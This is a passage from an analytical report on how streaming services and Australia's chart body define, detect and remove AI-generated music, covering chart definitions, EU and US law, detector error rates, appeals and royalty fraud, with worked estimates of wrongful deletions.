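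The Australian Recording Industry Association, which compiles Australia's official charts, has published definitions of both terms. ARIA treats a track as AI-generated if AI made "the entirety or the primary portion of the creative elements of the recording". It gives three examples:

- AI generated the lead vocal.
- AI generated a key instrumental performance.
- The whole track came from a prompt.

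A track is AI-assisted if humans substantially created it and performed the lead vocal and primary instruments, and AI supplied some of its expressive elements.

The chart rule took effect with the chart dated 31 August. DW's *Australia's music chart bars fully AI-generated music* (2026) reports that wholly AI-generated tracks no longer qualify. If ARIA excludes everything that meets its definition of "AI-generated", the rule goes further than the headline suggests, because an AI lead vocal alone meets that definition.

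ARIA's test is clearer than Tidal's or Apple's for two of the five songs. It classifies the song with a generated singer as AI-generated, even though a person wrote the lyrics. It classifies the human recording with generated backing vocals as AI-assisted, as long as people performed the lead vocal and main instruments. ARIA's definitions cover only the recording, so an invented face or AI-generated cover art doesn't affect the classification.

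The Australian chart would apparently bar a song in which a person sings over an AI-generated backing track, because AI performed the key instruments. But Tidal would keep the song on its service, and Apple Music would probably require a Track tag.

"Key" and "primary" still require judgement. In a dance track without vocals, it may be hard to decide whether a generated drum pattern is a key performance. But ARIA has to make such decisions only for songs popular enough to chart, and it can ask the record company how they were made. Tidal must sort tens of millions of tracks from suppliers it often does not know. Its mistakes also do more harm, since a song that ARIA wrongly keeps off the chart can still be played.

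Common definitions are of little use unless suppliers can send the same information to every service. DDEX, the standards body behind the format Spotify uses for AI Credits, is working on this, but its AI declaration standards were still in development in May 2026, according to the distributor Tunearo. Tunearo expects to have to include AI declaration fields in everything it delivers once the standards are final. Spotify had already started testing its credits in April, so some distributors were evidently ahead of others.

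Detailed credits could support several policies. A distributor might record that AI generated the vocals and a person played the guitar. Spotify could display those credits, Apple could require a Track tag, and ARIA could see that the lead vocal disqualifies the song. Tidal could see that AI had not made the whole recording. A supplier who sends only "AI-generated" or "AI-assisted" gives each service much less information for applying its policy, especially if the service draws the line between the two differently from the supplier.

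The law firm Venable (2026) makes the related argument that rights and disclosures "should follow function". It distinguishes, for example, tools that imitate identifiable performers from tools that detect, label or license music. This favours describing what AI did over applying one label to all music made with it. But musicians would have to keep track of the tools they use, distributors would have to collect that information, and its accuracy would still depend on people reporting honestly.

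Apple's categories differ from those in Spotify's credits. Apple treats the sound recording as one item but also asks about artwork, video and the artist's identity. Spotify's credits distinguish vocals, instruments and post-production within the recording. Until the formats converge, a distributor will have to translate one set of answers into the other. The distributor will also have to judge for itself what counts as "material".

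### What the law requires

Neither EU nor US law requires a streaming service to delete a song just because AI made it. The closest rule is Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which imposes transparency duties.

The most relevant duty applies to providers, the companies that develop AI systems or put them on the market under their own names. Providers of systems that generate synthetic audio must ensure that the output is "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". The duty has applied since 2 August 2026, and generators on the market before then had until 2 December to comply. It also covers companies outside the EU that offer their systems there, including Suno, which is American.

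Under the Act, providers need not mark output where the AI performs "an assistive function for standard editing" or does not substantially alter the user's input. This exception would probably cover software that masters a finished recording or separates it into parts. It probably would not cover a generator that creates a backing vocal, even though Tidal and ARIA would both treat the finished song as AI-assisted.

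The Act separately requires deployers to disclose deepfakes. Deployers are people and organisations that use an AI system other than for personal, non-professional purposes. The Act defines deepfakes as AI-generated or manipulated images, audio or video that resemble existing people, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. A commercial release with a convincing clone of a real singer's voice could fall under this rule. An original song by an invented singer probably does not, because the singer resembles no real person. For evidently artistic works, deployers must still disclose the AI use, but only in a way that does not spoil people's enjoyment of the work.

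Article 50 puts no general duty on streaming services to label music that other people upload. Tidal, Apple and Spotify can read a generator's markers, but the article doesn't require them to show the result to listeners. If Spotify offers its upcoming AI remix tool in the EU under its own name, it will probably count as a provider and have to mark the remixes.

The markers will help Tidal as much as Apple, because a service could use them to check a supplier's declaration, attach a label or select tracks for deletion. But they will not settle the hard cases. A marker in the song with human lyrics would show only that a generator produced the audio. If a marker in a generated backing vocal survives mixing, a service that checks only whether a marker is present could mistake a human recording for a generated one. To avoid that mistake, the service would need to know how much of the track came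 from the generator.

US copyright law concerns ownership rather than disclosure. According to Venable's summary of the US Copyright Office's position, copyright protects human-authored expression in a work that includes AI material, but not purely AI-generated material. In a January 2025 report, the Office concluded that prompts alone do not give users of current systems enough control to make them authors of the output. A federal appeals court confirmed in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025) that a work needs a human author to qualify for copyright.

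A song generated from one prompt and left unedited probably has no US copyright in its tune or recording. If a person wrote the lyrics, the songwriter owns the words but probably not the AI-generated music or singing. A human recording keeps its protection if AI-generated backing vocals are added, but the protection may not cover those vocals. Using an invented face for the artist or AI-generated cover art does not affect the rights in the music.

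US copyright law gives some support to Tidal's summer policy of withholding royalties but very little to the ban that replaced it. A streaming service normally pays for a recording because somebody owns it, so it could argue that it owes nothing for one without an owner, although its contract with the distributor might still require payment. Services may lawfully stream music that nobody owns, so the lack of copyright is not a reason to delete a song, and Tidal does not base its ban on copyright.

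The AI Act supports labelling more clearly, because it addresses synthetic audio by making the audio's origin known. But it does not require services to carry such audio, so Tidal can set a stricter rule for its own catalogue.

Under that rule, Tidal could remove music whose maker would count as an author under copyright law. Venable notes that copyright questions depend heavily on human selection, arrangement and modification. A musician who cuts up AI-generated fragments and rearranges them might therefore own the copyright in the arrangement. Tidal could still delete the recording if it decides that AI made every component.

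## Whether detection is accurate enough to delete music

Tidal relies on software to find the tracks it will delete, so musicians could lose recordings that the software mistakes for AI. Nathalie Birocheau, chief executive of Tidal's detection partner Ircam Amplify, says it wrongly flags fewer than 0.02% of human-made tracks. But *MUSEBENCH* (Liu, Meerza and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company's detector flagged 9.0% of the human-made clips it was tested on. Tidal's own figures rule out an error rate that high across its catalogue, but they do not show that the rate is as low as 0.02%.

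### How software recognises generated audio

A music generator works with a compressed description of a song, which it has to expand into tens of thousands of audio samples per second. Most generators do this in stages, using neural-network layers called transposed convolutions. Each layer multiplies the number of samples by a fixed factor, called its stride, and leaves faint extra energy at evenly spaced frequencies. Darius Afchar and colleagues at Deezer worked out the mathematics in *A Fourier Explanation of AI-music Artifacts* (2025). Dugelay, Barand and colleagues summarise and extend that work in *Improved Robustness in AI-Generated Music Detection* (2026).

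A layer with stride *k* produces ⌊*k*/2⌋ + 1 peaks, where the brackets mean rounding down. For example, a layer with a stride of 8 turns 6,000 samples per second into 48,000. Audio at that rate can hold frequencies up to 24 kHz, so the layer leaves five peaks, at 0, 6, 12, 18 and 24 kHz. Real generators stack several layers, which makes the pattern more complex.

The positions of the peaks depend on the generator's design. Afchar's team trained the same design on different music collections and found the peaks in the same places. A detector can therefore recognise a generator's output in any genre, but a generator with a new design may produce peaks in places the detector was not trained to check.

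The Deezer method has four steps:

1. Average the strength of each frequency over the whole excerpt, which gives a single curve.
2. Subtract a smooth baseline from the curve, so that only narrow peaks remain.
3. Keep the part between 5 and 16 kHz, where the peaks are most useful for telling AI music from other music.
4. Pass the heights of the peaks to a classifier, which turns them into a score between 0 and 1.

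The classifier is a logistic regression, which multiplies the height at each frequency by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a score. A training program adjusts the weights using thousands of tracks of known origin, until AI tracks score close to 1 and human tracks close to 0. Other detectors use larger neural networks that learn their own cues from a spectrogram, an image of how a sound's frequencies change over time.

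Someone has to choose a threshold, the score above which a track counts as AI-generated. In a hypothetical test of 1,000 AI tracks and 1,000 human ones, a detector with a threshold of 0.5 might miss 10 AI tracks and wrongly flag 20 human ones. At 0.95, it might miss 80 AI tracks but wrongly flag only one human track. The lower threshold may be acceptable for a label that a musician can get corrected. A service that deletes music has good reason to choose the higher one, even though it would miss more AI tracks. Tidal does not appear to have published its threshold.

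### High scores on familiar music, lower ones elsewhere

*AI-Generated Music Detection and its Challenges*, a January 2025 paper by Afchar, Meseguer-Brocal and Hennequin, said that basic neural networks could easily exceed 99% accuracy. It warned that such scores might not hold for altered audio or unfamiliar generators.

In a paper co-written with Deezer researchers, Dugelay and colleagues used the first 30 seconds of 5,000 songs from Suno v5 and 5,000 human recordings from the Free Music Archive, an online library. On unedited audio, 99.9% of the tracks their detector flagged were AI-generated. If the test set was half human, like the full dataset, the detector wrongly flagged about one human track in 1,000, or 0.1%. That is excellent for a research system, but Ircam Amplify says its own rate is below 0.02%, a fifth of that.

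Ordinary editing can move or weaken the peaks. After one common kind of edit, the original Deezer method, when trained only on unedited music, recognised almost none of the Suno songs. Dugelay and colleagues redesigned the detector and trained it on edited examples, after which it recognised about 98% of them. But the training also made the detector slightly worse on unedited music, where the share of its flags that were correct fell from 99.9% to 99.5%. This implies that about five of every 1,000 tracks it flagged were made by humans, instead of one.

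Human musicians edit their recordings. *Distinguishing AI-Generated Music from Edited Audio as a Hard-Negative Robustness Task* (2026) therefore tests whether a detector can tell edited and processed non-AI versions of songs from AI-generated versions of related songs. This is closer to what a streaming service needs than a test in which every human track is unedited.

Detectors can also be less accurate on music from generators they were not trained on. *Melody or Machine*, by Batra et al., presents a detector that reached an F1 score of 0.993 on a widely used set of songs but 0.925 on a harder set with generators that were not in its training data. F1 combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of AI tracks found, and a perfect detector scores 1. Dugelay and colleagues say their detector does not work on generators outside its training data, although retraining it takes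 few resources.

Liu and colleagues ran the broadest comparison. They assembled more than 361,000 tracks, with music from ten generators, and tested 11 detectors on 10-second clips. They trained nine of the detectors and used two commercial services, including Ircam Amplify, as sold. They then repeated the training with one generator left out each time. Separately, they ran the detectors on 8,672 human-made tracks uploaded to the Free Music Archive before 2010.

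| Detector | Human tracks wrongly flagged, main test | AI tracks missed, main test | AI tracks missed from the hardest unseen generator | Older human tracks wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deezer's published method | 2.0% | 2.8% | 97.3% | 5.6% |
| AST, a neural network | 0.0% | 0.0% | 7.4% | 20.2% |
| ResNet18+Spec, a neural network | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.9% | 71.6% |
| Ircam Amplify | 9.0% | 28.9% | not tested | not tested |

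ResNet18+Spec made almost no errors in the main test and performed best on music from generators it hadn't been trained on, but it flagged nearly three quarters of the older human tracks as AI-generated. It may have learned what its human training tracks sounded like and treated anything different as AI-generated. Deezer's method made far fewer mistakes with the older music but missed nearly everything from some unseen generators, though it missed only 1.7% of Suno's songs even when it hadn't been trained on them.

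These results don't directly measure Deezer's system, because Liu's team trained its own version of the published method. But they show that a vendor's error rate on its own test music may be a poor predictor of its error rate on old recordings or uncommon genres, both of which Tidal carries.

Some researchers look for musical cues instead of traces in the frequency spectrum. *Beyond Artifacts* (2026) describes a detector that examines vocals, audio effects and song structure, and performs well on recent generators. It warns that any detector with a fixed set of cues may gradually become outdated. Musical cues also carry a risk for human artists. Liu and colleagues found AI-generated piano passages with more than ten simultaneous notes, which no pianist could play with one finger per key, but a person programming a synthesizer could write the same passages.

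### AI-assisted recordings

Tidal's ban exempts AI-assisted music, so its detector has to distinguish that music from AI-generated music. Liu and colleagues show how AI processing might make a human recording look generated. They passed a single click through EnCodec, a neural network that compresses audio, and found regular ripples in the frequencies of the result. The ripples came from the way EnCodec rebuilt the sound, not from any AI-generated music in the click. AI software built in a similar way could presumably leave such ripples in a band's recordings when the band uses it to repair or separate them, even if the performance was entirely the band's own.

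Liu's team also tested human pieces that a generator had remade following musicians' suggestions, and Ircam Amplify's detector flagged about 60% of them. These flags might not be mistakes under Tidal's rules, because the generator had produced the new audio. Tests of ordinary AI-assisted recordings, such as a band's song with generated backing vocals, would be more useful for judging the ban. Dugelay and colleagues warn that a detector that can only label music as AI or human may unfairly penalise legitimate mixtures of the two.

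### Where the 0.02% figure comes from

Ircam Amplify is the commercial arm of IRCAM, a French institute for research on music and sound. It claimed 98.5% accuracy for its detector at launch in 2024, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Ircam Amplify unveils AI tool to detect AI-generated music*. TechRound reported that the company trained a neural network on human music and publicly available collections of AI-generated music. The detector analyses only the audio and gives each track a probability of being AI-generated.

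Ircam Amplify does not appear to have said how it arrived at a false positive rate below 0.02%, including how many human tracks it tested, what kinds of music they were and which threshold it used. An undated IRCAM page makes a much weaker claim of 99% accuracy with "less than 1% false positives". Both claims can be true, and they may refer to different thresholds or versions of the detector, but IRCAM's limit for false positives is 50 times higher.

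Even if a detector made no mistakes, the company would need to test it on about 15,000 randomly chosen human tracks to be 95% confident that its false-positive rate was below 0.02%. The tracks would also have to resemble Tidal's catalogue.

Liu and colleagues tested Ircam Amplify on 1,990 human tracks, and it flagged about 180 of them as AI-generated. At a false-positive rate of 0.02%, it would probably have flagged none, or perhaps one.

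The detector probably makes fewer mistakes on Tidal, because Liu's team gave it only 10 seconds of each track and used a threshold of 0.5, while Tidal has whole songs and may have set a stricter threshold. Longer clips helped other detectors considerably. The false positive rate of Deezer's method, for example, fell from 2.0% to about 0.7% with 30-second clips. If Ircam Amplify's rate fell by a similar proportion, it would still be about 3%, or 150 times the company's figure. A stricter threshold could reduce it further, though nobody outside the company can tell by how much.

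Liu's team nevertheless calls Ircam Amplify's detector conservative, because 98.6% of its flags were correct. That percentage depends on the mix of music, and it matches the full benchmark's mix of about nine AI tracks for every human one. With equal numbers of each, only about 89% of the flags would be correct at the same error rates.

The detector caught all 250 songs in the test from Suno, the generator that matters most to Tidal. Those songs came from versions 2 to 3.5, and Suno has since moved to v6. The AI share that Tidal detected peaked two months after v6 replaced the older models, which suggests that the detector recognises the new version too. The detector did much worse on other generators, missing 30% of the songs from Udio and 79% of those from Google's Lyria RealTime.

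If the detector finds every Suno song but only half of the songs made with other AI generators, Suno's true share of the AI-generated music on Tidal is about 89%, not 94%. The ban would also affect Suno's users more than people who use a generator the detector often misses.

Detectors are also weak on altered audio. *The AI Music Arms Race* (Cros Vila, Sturm and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on 30,000 full tracks and found that a simple conversion of the audio easily fooled a commercial one. Dugelay and colleagues identify it as Ircam Amplify's. In Liu's test, the same detector missed between 26% and 64% of AI tracks after ordinary file compression, though Ircam Amplify may have improved it since. These failures leave AI-generated music on Tidal but do not cause Tidal to delete human music.

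Streaming services have an easier task than broadcasters because they receive complete songs. Lopez-Ayala, Cabello and colleagues (2026) found in *AI-generated music detection in broadcast monitoring* that detectors that do well on streaming audio fell below an F1 score of 0.6 when the music played behind speech.

### How many human tracks Tidal could remove

Even a very small error rate affects many musicians in a catalogue as large as Tidal's. The calculation for new music starts from Tidal's forecast that it will refuse up to 85,000 tracks a day:

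- 85,000 ÷ 0.43 ≈ 198,000 deliveries a day
- 198,000 − 85,000 ≈ 113,000 deliveries that are not fully AI-generated
- 113,000 × 0.0002 ≈ 23 wrongly refused tracks a day

That comes to more than 8,000 a year. *Tidal Bans AI-Generated Music, Deleting 29 Million Songs From The App* (Parrish, 2026) reports a forecast of 80,000 refusals. With that forecast, the daily number is 21.

For the existing catalogue, the calculation starts from the 27 million tracks that Tidal has tagged:

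- 27 million ÷ 0.063 ≈ 429 million tracks in the catalogue
- 429 million − 27 million ≈ 402 million other tracks
- 402 million × 0.0002 ≈ 80,000 wrongly deleted tracks

The results grow in direct proportion to the error rate, as the next table shows.

| False positive rate | Tracks wrongly refused per day | Tracks wrongly deleted from the catalogue | Mistakes as a share of refusals | Mistakes as a share of deletions |
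|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | 23 | 80,000 | 0.03% | 0.3% |
| 0.1% | 113 | 402,000 | 0.1% | 1.5% |
| 1% | 1,130 | 4 million | 1.3% | 15% |

Deleting tracks from the existing catalogue is riskier than refusing new deliveries because the catalogue holds far more human music for each AI track. If a detector wrongly flagged 1% of human tracks, about one deletion in seven would be a mistake, compared with about one refusal in 75.

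Tidal's false positive rate must be lower than the 9.0% in Liu's test, which would mean about 36 million wrongly tagged tracks, more than Tidal has tagged in total. Even if every tag were wrong, the rate would be only 6.3%, and many of the tags must be right. A rate of 1% is harder to rule out from the published numbers. But it would put an AI badge on one in every 100 human songs, so an artist with ten albums would typically find at least one song wrongly tagged. Musicians would have had plenty of chances to notice since July, so the true rate is probably well below 1%.

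The estimates depend on several assumptions:

- **Tidal has scanned its whole catalogue.** If it has scanned only part, the published figures set a looser limit on the error rate.
- **The other tracks are all music that Tidal allows.** Some are AI-generated tracks that the detector missed. If it missed 29% of them, as in Liu's test, about 78,000 of the daily deliveries would be permitted music instead of 113,000, and 16 of them a day would be wrongly refused at 0.02%.
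- **The error rate is the same for all music.** Mistakes may instead cluster in certain genres, or among musicians who use particular software. An artist could then lose a whole album.
- **Tidal acts on the detector's result alone.** Human checks before deletion would reduce the number of mistakes.
- **Each track goes through the detector once.** If Tidal scans its catalogue again with every new version, each scan could add new mistakes.

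Tidal could measure its detector's error rate by checking how often it tags tracks that reached the service before, say, 2020. Text-to-song generators such as Suno did not exist then, so nearly every tag would be a mistake. Tidal could also exempt those tracks from deletion, using its own record of the delivery date, which an uploader cannot change. This would protect much of the back catalogue and spare almost no AI-generated music. Tidal does not appear to have said whether it does either.

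### What one mistake costs

The harm to a musician depends heavily on what the service does with a flagged track.

| Measure | While the mistake lasts | What a correction can restore |
|---|---|---|
| Label | The track still plays and earns money, but listeners think AI made it, and some may have chosen to block such music | The label disappears, but some fans may keep their doubts |
| Demonetisation | Listeners can play the track, but the musician earns nothing | The service can pay the missing royalties if it kept count of the plays |
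| Exclusion from recommendations | The track earns money from people who look for it, but few new listeners find it | Future recommendations, but not the listeners it would have gained |
| Deletion | Nobody can play the track on the service, and it earns nothing | The track itself, but not the lost plays, and perhaps not its place in users' playlists |

Demonetisation is the easiest mistake to correct, because the service can repay the lost money. At the 0.7 cents per stream in the earlier example, a song with 10,000 plays a month loses €70 a month. The service can't restore the attention a new song would have had in its first week.

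The musician, the distributor or a fan will eventually notice that a song has been deleted, whereas a musician whose song drops out of recommendations may blame the fall in plays on bad luck. Wrongly deleting a song does more damage per day than wrongly dropping it from recommendations, but the mistake may be corrected sooner.

Deletion also makes a wrong tag harder to notice. While the song stays on Tidal, any listener can play it and judge whether the tag makes sense, but after deletion only Tidal and people who own a copy can.

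### How a wrongly flagged musician could appeal

*Are you for real?*, a blog post about early detectors, warned that they would wrongly flag thousands of tracks and hurt the musicians who made them unless the tools came with a reasonable appeal process. After Tidal published its June policy, a guitarist on the forum thread *Tidal AI policy* expected there to be an appeal process, but not one that favoured artists.

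Since August, Tidal has had a form for disputing tags. It does not appear to have published how many artists have used the form, how many tags it has withdrawn or how long its decisions have taken. Those numbers would be the best public evidence of the detector's mistakes, although they would not include musicians who never noticed that their music was tagged.

Appeals are harder when nobody can see why the software flagged a song. Boles objected that Tidal was asking artists to trust a tool they cannot inspect, and wanted the company to publish an appeals route before 9 December. Dugelay and colleagues argue that detectors should be interpretable for this reason. Their detector shows which frequencies led to its result, so a musician could point out that a particular synthesizer or effect produces peaks at the same frequencies. A musician given only a probability has nothing specific to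 dispute and would have to offer other evidence, such as project files, early demos or video of the recording session.

Reviewing appeals should be affordable if the detector is as accurate as Ircam Amplify claims. If all 80,000 wrongly deleted tracks led to appeals and one reviewer could handle 20 a day, the work would take 4,000 working days, or about a year for 17 people. One or two more people could handle the 23 mistakes a day among new deliveries. Dishonest appeals from people who upload AI music would add work, perhaps a lot. But at an error rate of 1%, Tidal would need 50 times as many reviewers for the genuine appeals alone.

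Dugelay and colleagues advise against any automatic enforcement. They write that wrongly flagging human music can cause "irreparable financial and reputational harm". They recommend that people review cases and treat the detector's score as only one piece of evidence. Tidal cannot have people listen to 27 million tracks, but it could have them check the most-played ones before deleting any of those. Wrongly tagged songs by working musicians are probably more common among these than among unplayed tracks.

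### When suppliers lie

Declared labels avoid most of these mistakes, because a supplier has little reason to call a human recording AI-generated, but they miss the AI tracks that dishonest suppliers don't declare. As a rough example, suppose a service receives 85,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day and suppliers declare half of them. Declarations alone would miss 42,500. A detector that misses 5% would miss 4,250, so it would find 38,250 more AI tracks a day than declarations do. At a false positive rate of 0.02%, it would also wrongly flag 23 human tracks a day, or one for roughly every 1,700 additional AI tracks it finds. At a rate of 1%, it would wrongly flag one human track for every 34 additional AI tracks.

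A service that labels AI-generated music might accept either ratio if it corrects mistakes quickly. If it deletes the music instead, real musicians lose their recordings every day even at the better ratio, and Tidal has not shown that it achieves that ratio.

Tidal could reduce the risk by treating its two checks differently. If a supplier declares that AI made the whole recording, Tidal can refuse it with little risk to human musicians. If only the detector flags a track, Tidal could hide it and ask the distributor for evidence before deleting it. Dishonest suppliers could still invent evidence, but doing so for thousands of songs would take much longer than leaving a tag blank.

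## Whether removal protects musicians better than milder measures

Fully AI-generated tracks make up more than 40% of the music that Tidal and Deezer receive, but they attract at most 3% of plays on the services that publish listening figures. Deleting these tracks can help musicians only if they are taking money or attention from musicians now.

### Many deliveries, few plays

Apple and Deezer have both said how much of the listening on their services is to AI-generated music, though they may measure it differently.

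| Service | Date | Share of listening |
|---|---|---|
| Deezer | September 2025 | about 0.5% of streams |
| Apple Music | April 2026 | below 0.5% of usage |
| Apple Music | May 2026 | significantly less than 1% of plays |
| Deezer | July and October 2026 | 1% to 3% of streams |

Apple's April figure comes from Oliver Schusser's interview. TechRadar reported it as 0.5% of users, which is a different quantity. If every subscriber played one generated song a month, all of them would be users of AI music, but those songs would be a tiny share of plays. The May figure comes from an open letter to the music industry, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple Music shares what it is doing to ‘keep music fair’*.

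Spotify does not appear to have published a share for AI-generated music. Caixin Global (2026) reported that the head of Tencent Music, which owns the Chinese streaming service QQ Music, told investors in March of "explosive growth" in AI-generated songs. That growth is in the supply of songs, which on Deezer has been a poor guide to how much people listen to them.

AI music's share of plays is lower than its share of deliveries partly because deliveries are mostly new music, while people spend much of their listening time on songs that are years old. Any new track therefore starts with a small share of plays. A fairer comparison is with the whole catalogue, where AI tracks make up 6.3% on Tidal. They still get far fewer plays than that share would suggest, but the difference is much smaller than the delivery figures imply.

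Deezer says AI tracks get a low share of plays because it leaves them out of recommendations and editorial playlists. Apple's figures cast some doubt on this, because Apple reports an even lower share and has announced no such exclusion. Fake plays may explain the difference, since Deezer's share falls to between 0.15% and 0.45% without them, and Apple may have left them out of its count. AI music may therefore make up about the same share of real listening on both services. Excluding an obscure track from recommendations may change little, because it would rarely be recommended anyway.

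AI music still reaches many people, though in small amounts. Deezer reports that nearly 57% of the more than 53,000 people who joined in October already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists. This is consistent with AI music making up less than 1% of plays, since a listener may have only one such track among several hundred songs.

The 57% figure is also very sensitive to detection errors. If each new subscriber brings 1,000 human-made songs and the detector wrongly flags 0.1% of them, about 63% of these subscribers will have at least one flagged song even if they have no AI music. Deezer claims an error rate below 0.01%. At 0.01%, the proportion would be about 10%. Some of the 57% are therefore probably mistakes, even if the detector is as accurate as Deezer claims.

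### What AI tracks take from the royalty pool

Suppose a service has $10 million in its royalty pool for a month and counts 1 billion plays, so each play is worth one cent. If AI tracks account for 1% of plays, their rightsholders receive $100,000 that would otherwise go to other rightsholders. The loss is the same whether listeners would have chosen a human artist instead or turned the app off, because the service pays out the whole pool either way.

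Most of that money comes from fake plays. By Deezer's figure for 2025, up to 85% of the AI plays would be fraudulent, or 8.5 million of the 10 million. If the service cancels all 8.5 million, AI tracks have 1.5 million of the remaining 991.5 million plays and collect about $15,000. This returns about $85,000 to other rightsholders without removing any songs. However, 85% is a maximum. If the usual figure is 70%, AI tracks keep about $30,000.

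Most of the fraud Deezer found in 2025 involved music that it had not identified as fully AI-generated. Deezer says 8% of all streams on the service were fraudulent that year. If AI tracks account for 1% to 3% of streams and 85% of those are fake, fake streams of AI tracks make up 0.85% to 2.55% of all streams, which is less than a third of the fraudulent streams. The fraction was probably smaller in 2025, when Deezer put the AI share of streams lower.

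The next table shows what a musician with 100,000 genuine plays would earn from the same $10 million pool if 8% of all plays were fake, 85% of AI plays were fake and the service caught every fake.

| What the service does | Musician's pay if AI tracks get 1% of plays | Musician's pay if AI tracks get 3% of plays |
|---|---|---|
| Pays for every play | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Cancels fake plays of AI tracks only | $1,009 | $1,026 |
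| Cancels fake plays of all music | $1,087 | $1,087 |
| Also pays nothing for real plays of AI tracks | $1,089 | $1,092 |
| Also deletes the AI tracks | $1,089 | $1,092 |

Cancelling fake plays of all music raises the musician's pay the most. Withholding royalties from AI music adds $2 to $5, and deleting the AI tracks adds nothing more.

Like Deezer, Apple cancels fake plays. *Measuring Impact*, its guide for suppliers, describes daily reports of flagged streams, monthly reports of excluded streams and statements of the resulting changes to royalties. Apfelpatient reports that Apple said in an open letter in May that it had blocked two billion streams.

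### Why generators help with fraud

No service catches every fake play, and AI music generators make them harder to find. The US Department of Justice announced in 2026 that a North Carolina musician had pleaded guilty to a scheme involving hundreds of thousands of AI-generated songs, according to the law firm Venable (2026). The Next Web (2026) puts the fraud at $8 million.

At one cent a play, earning $8 million takes 800 million plays. Someone with 200 songs would need 4 million plays of each, and a service would probably notice if an unknown act had 200 hits. With 200,000 songs, each needs only 4,000 plays, which is unremarkable even for a minor act. These numbers are illustrative, not taken from the case, but they show why a fraudster would want so many tracks.

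This is a good argument for withholding royalties from all fully AI-generated music, as Tidal has done since July. Tidal only has to recognise that a song is AI-generated, because a tagged track earns nothing no matter who plays it, whereas a service that cancels only fake plays has to recognise the bots. If fraud detection missed half the fake AI plays in the 1% example, AI tracks would collect nearly $58,000. Tidal's rule would return all of that to other rightsholders, making the rule worth considerably more than the table shows.

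Deletion has no such advantage, because a track that the detector misses escapes both rules. Complete Music Update describes an "arms race" in which some uploaders use software to remove the traces that detectors pick up. People who upload for money have the strongest reason to do this under either rule.

Growth in AI listening would not make deletion more useful for protecting royalties, though a supporter of removal could fairly say that the present sums are a poor guide to the future. Deezer cites a study by CISAC, the international confederation of authors' societies, and the consultancy PMP Strategy, which found that nearly 25% of creators' revenue, or as much as €4 billion, could be at risk by 2028. Current AI listening is nowhere near that level, but its share on Deezer has at least doubled since September 2025. If AI tracks reached a quarter of all plays, withholding their royalties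 would still return the same money to musicians as deleting them, and deletion would also remove music that a great many subscribers wanted.

### What else musicians could gain from deletion

Tidal complains that AI tracks bury other music, a loss of attention that royalty rules do not prevent. Even if a generated song earns nothing, a listener who finds it instead of a new band may never hear the band, buy its records or go to its concerts.

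Tracks that nobody plays are most likely to make other music harder to find in new-release lists and in searches for artists' names, where people may scroll past them.

The effect on a new-release list is the easiest to estimate. Tidal receives about 198,000 tracks a day, of which about 113,000 are not identified as fully AI-generated. Removing the identified AI tracks would raise a new song's chance of appearing in a random selection of the day's releases by 75%, but the song would still compete with about 113,000 others. Editors and recommendation software already choose most of what people see, and they can leave out tagged tracks without the service deleting them.

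Tidal found that 96% of tagged tracks had no plays in three months, which also suggests that its software isn't giving AI tracks many of the automatic plays that new musicians need. If the software regularly tried out new AI tracks on listeners this way, many more of them would have at least one play. A count of how often tagged tracks appear in search results would be much better evidence than play counts of whether they bury musicians' work.

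Deleting AI-generated songs has a clearer advantage over excluding them from recommendations when people have already saved them. Exclusion doesn't remove a song from anyone's playlist, and if Deezer's 57% figure is even roughly right, many playlists contain an AI-generated song. Deleting these songs would free some listening time for other music, but it would also take away songs that people had chosen to keep, perhaps without knowing that AI made them. With a label, those people would know and could decide for themselves. GeekRadar makes a similar point about people who search for a tagged track, which they could still play under the summer rules.

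Impersonation is the best reason to delete individual tracks. A label doesn't help a singer much if a fake song stays on the singer's own profile, and withholding royalties doesn't stop fans from hearing it. But Tidal was already removing suspected impersonators before the ban, so the ban adds only the removal of fully AI-generated fakes that those checks missed. Nobody seems to have estimated how many there are. Spotify lets artists approve new releases before they appear on their profiles, which also stops fakes made without AI.

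Removing AI tracks saves storage, but this benefits Tidal more than musicians. If a lossless track takes up 25 megabytes, 27 million of them fill 675 terabytes. At an assumed price of two cents per gigabyte a month for ordinary cloud storage, one copy costs about $13,500 a month. Backups and versions in other formats could multiply that several times, but it would still be a modest sum for a company with a catalogue of 430 million tracks. Tidal must also keep paying to receive and scan new deliveries before it can refuse them. Deezer saved space without deleting the songs by no longer storing high-resolution versions of AI tracks, according to *Deezer says 44% of new uploads are AI music*.

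### Deezer's policy as an alternative

Deezer labels AI tracks using its own detector and excludes them from recommendations. Since July it has also promised to delete some tracks. Reports use the word "demonetise" for both Deezer and Tidal, but the two services treat royalties differently. Deezer pays nothing for fake plays (Michigan Public, *AI music is flooding streaming platforms*, 2026), but an AI track still earns money when a real person plays it.

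In October Wendel still listed "removing/demonetizing content" among Deezer's possible future actions. Deezer had already announced deletions in July, but no later announcement seems to have changed the rule on royalties.

The policies differ most for songs with real listeners.

| Fully AI-generated track | Tidal from July to 8 December | Tidal from 9 December | Deezer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody plays it | Stays | Deleted | Deleted after six months |
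| Only bots play it | Earns nothing; removed if Tidal detects fraud | Deleted | Earns nothing and is deleted if Deezer detects fraud |
| Real people play it | Stays but earns nothing | Deleted | Stays and earns royalties, but Deezer does not recommend it |

If Deezer's AI tracks are as little played as Tidal's, its six-month rule could eventually remove most of them. Deezer would then have nearly as few AI tracks as Tidal while keeping the ones people play. The rule also gives human musicians some protection when the detector wrongly flags their work, since one listener every six months should be enough to keep a track. Deezer would still delete a flagged track with no listeners. It does not appear to have said how many tracks it has deleted.

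Deezer says its detector misses about two AI tracks in 1,000 and wrongly flags fewer than one human-made track in 10,000. To reduce errors further, it tags whole albums instead of single tracks, which presumably helps because several tracks give the detector more evidence than one. But the 14 million tagged albums contain 42 million AI tracks, an average of three each, so many must be singles or short releases that provide little extra evidence. A human-made song on a mostly AI-generated album could also be wrongly tagged.

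Deezer currently excludes AI-generated music from recommendations, but people can still find it by searching. A search filter due by the end of the year will let them hide AI-generated tracks and albums, along with the artists behind them, but people who never turn it on will still see everything. Deezer could have turned the filter on by default and let interested listeners switch it off, which would protect musicians in search about as well as a ban does.

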